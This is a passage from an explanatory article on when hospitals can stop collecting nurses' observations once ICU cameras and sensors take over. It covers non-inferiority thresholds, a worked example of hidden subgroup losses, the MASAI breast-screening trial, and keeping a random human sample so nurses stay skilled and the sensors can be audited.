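Missing recordings aren't random, either. Sena and colleagues couldn't put a sensor on some patients because of intravenous lines, wounds or other equipment, and Zhang and colleagues excluded patients in isolation. Some of these patients may be among the sickest in the unit. A model that uses sensors therefore needs a way to work without them. *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (2025) describes a system that makes a separate prediction from each data source, then combines the predictions. If one source is missing, the system relies on the other. A hospital could treat nurses' reports as another source and request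 them whenever the camera is off.

Whether the human report remains useful will thus depend more on the item being reported than on the reporter's profession. "Restless: yes/no" will probably lose most of its value in a room with a good camera and microphone, while "Has the patient or family told you anything that worries you?" may keep its value much longer. An overall worry rating falls in between, and the calculation with 100 cues suggests it will lose value faster than specific questions about what the sensors miss.

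### Retiring an item

Before the hospital stops asking nurses a question, it should collect both their answers and the sensor's output for several months. It should then repeat the earlier test of whether the answers add information, this time with the sensor's output in the baseline model. Nurses should answer without seeing that output.

A statistically nonsignificant difference isn't enough to justify dropping the item, since a small trial may miss a real benefit. Before the trial, the hospital should decide how large a loss it would accept to save nurses' time, say one extra missed deterioration per 10,000 patients. It can drop the item only if the confidence interval excludes a larger loss.

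The average can also hide a serious loss in a small group. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients deteriorate, including 30 who were in isolation or had their camera off.

| Patients who deteriorate | Detected with the human item | Detected without it |
|---|---|---|
| 970 with working sensors | 679 (70%) | 679 (70%) |
| 30 without | 20 (67%) | 5 (17%) |
| All 1,000 | 699 (70%) | 684 (68%) |

Overall sensitivity falls by only 1.5 percentage points, but patients without sensors lose most of their protection. The hospital could retire the item for patients in rooms with working sensors and keep it for everyone else. It should make the same comparison for other unusual patients, such as those who have rare diseases or speak a language the microphone's software handles badly. If there are too few of them for a reliable estimate, it is safer to keep the item.

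Breast screening is an example of a careful reduction in human input. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) describes the MASAI trial, which compared the usual reading of mammograms by two radiologists with a system in which AI helped to decide whether one or two should read each scan. The new system cut the reading workload by 44.3% and found a similar number of cancers. Researchers then counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds, which could have revealed harm that the first results missed. The new system was no worse by a standard set in advance. Because the radiologists and the AI looked at the same images, the trial is better evidence about replacing human skill than about replacing information that only a person has. At least one radiologist also still read every scan.

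After retiring an item, the hospital should keep collecting it for a random sample of patients. Without those reports, it can't tell whether a software update has made the camera worse or whether a new treatment has changed how sick patients look. Where the sensor was trained on human assessments, as with delirium, the sample is also the only current set of answers to check it against.

The sample has to be large enough to keep nurses in practice. If 20 nurses see 10,000 patients a year between them, a 5% sample gives each nurse 25 reports a year, or about one every two weeks, which may be too few. Heydari points out that giving a task back to people doesn't immediately restore the skill it requires. Lack of practice can also make the hospital's own checks misleading, because if nurses' ratings get worse, the item will appear to add less each year and the camera will seem to have replaced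 more of their knowledge than it has.

Once a camera monitors restlessness, nurses may also change what they pay attention to. They might spend more time talking to patients and learn things the camera can't detect, or they might visit less often and learn less. The sample should therefore include an open question as well as the retired item. Outside the sample, nurses still need a way to report something unprompted and to call for help, because a random sample won't reliably include a patient whose daughter has just said he isn't himself.
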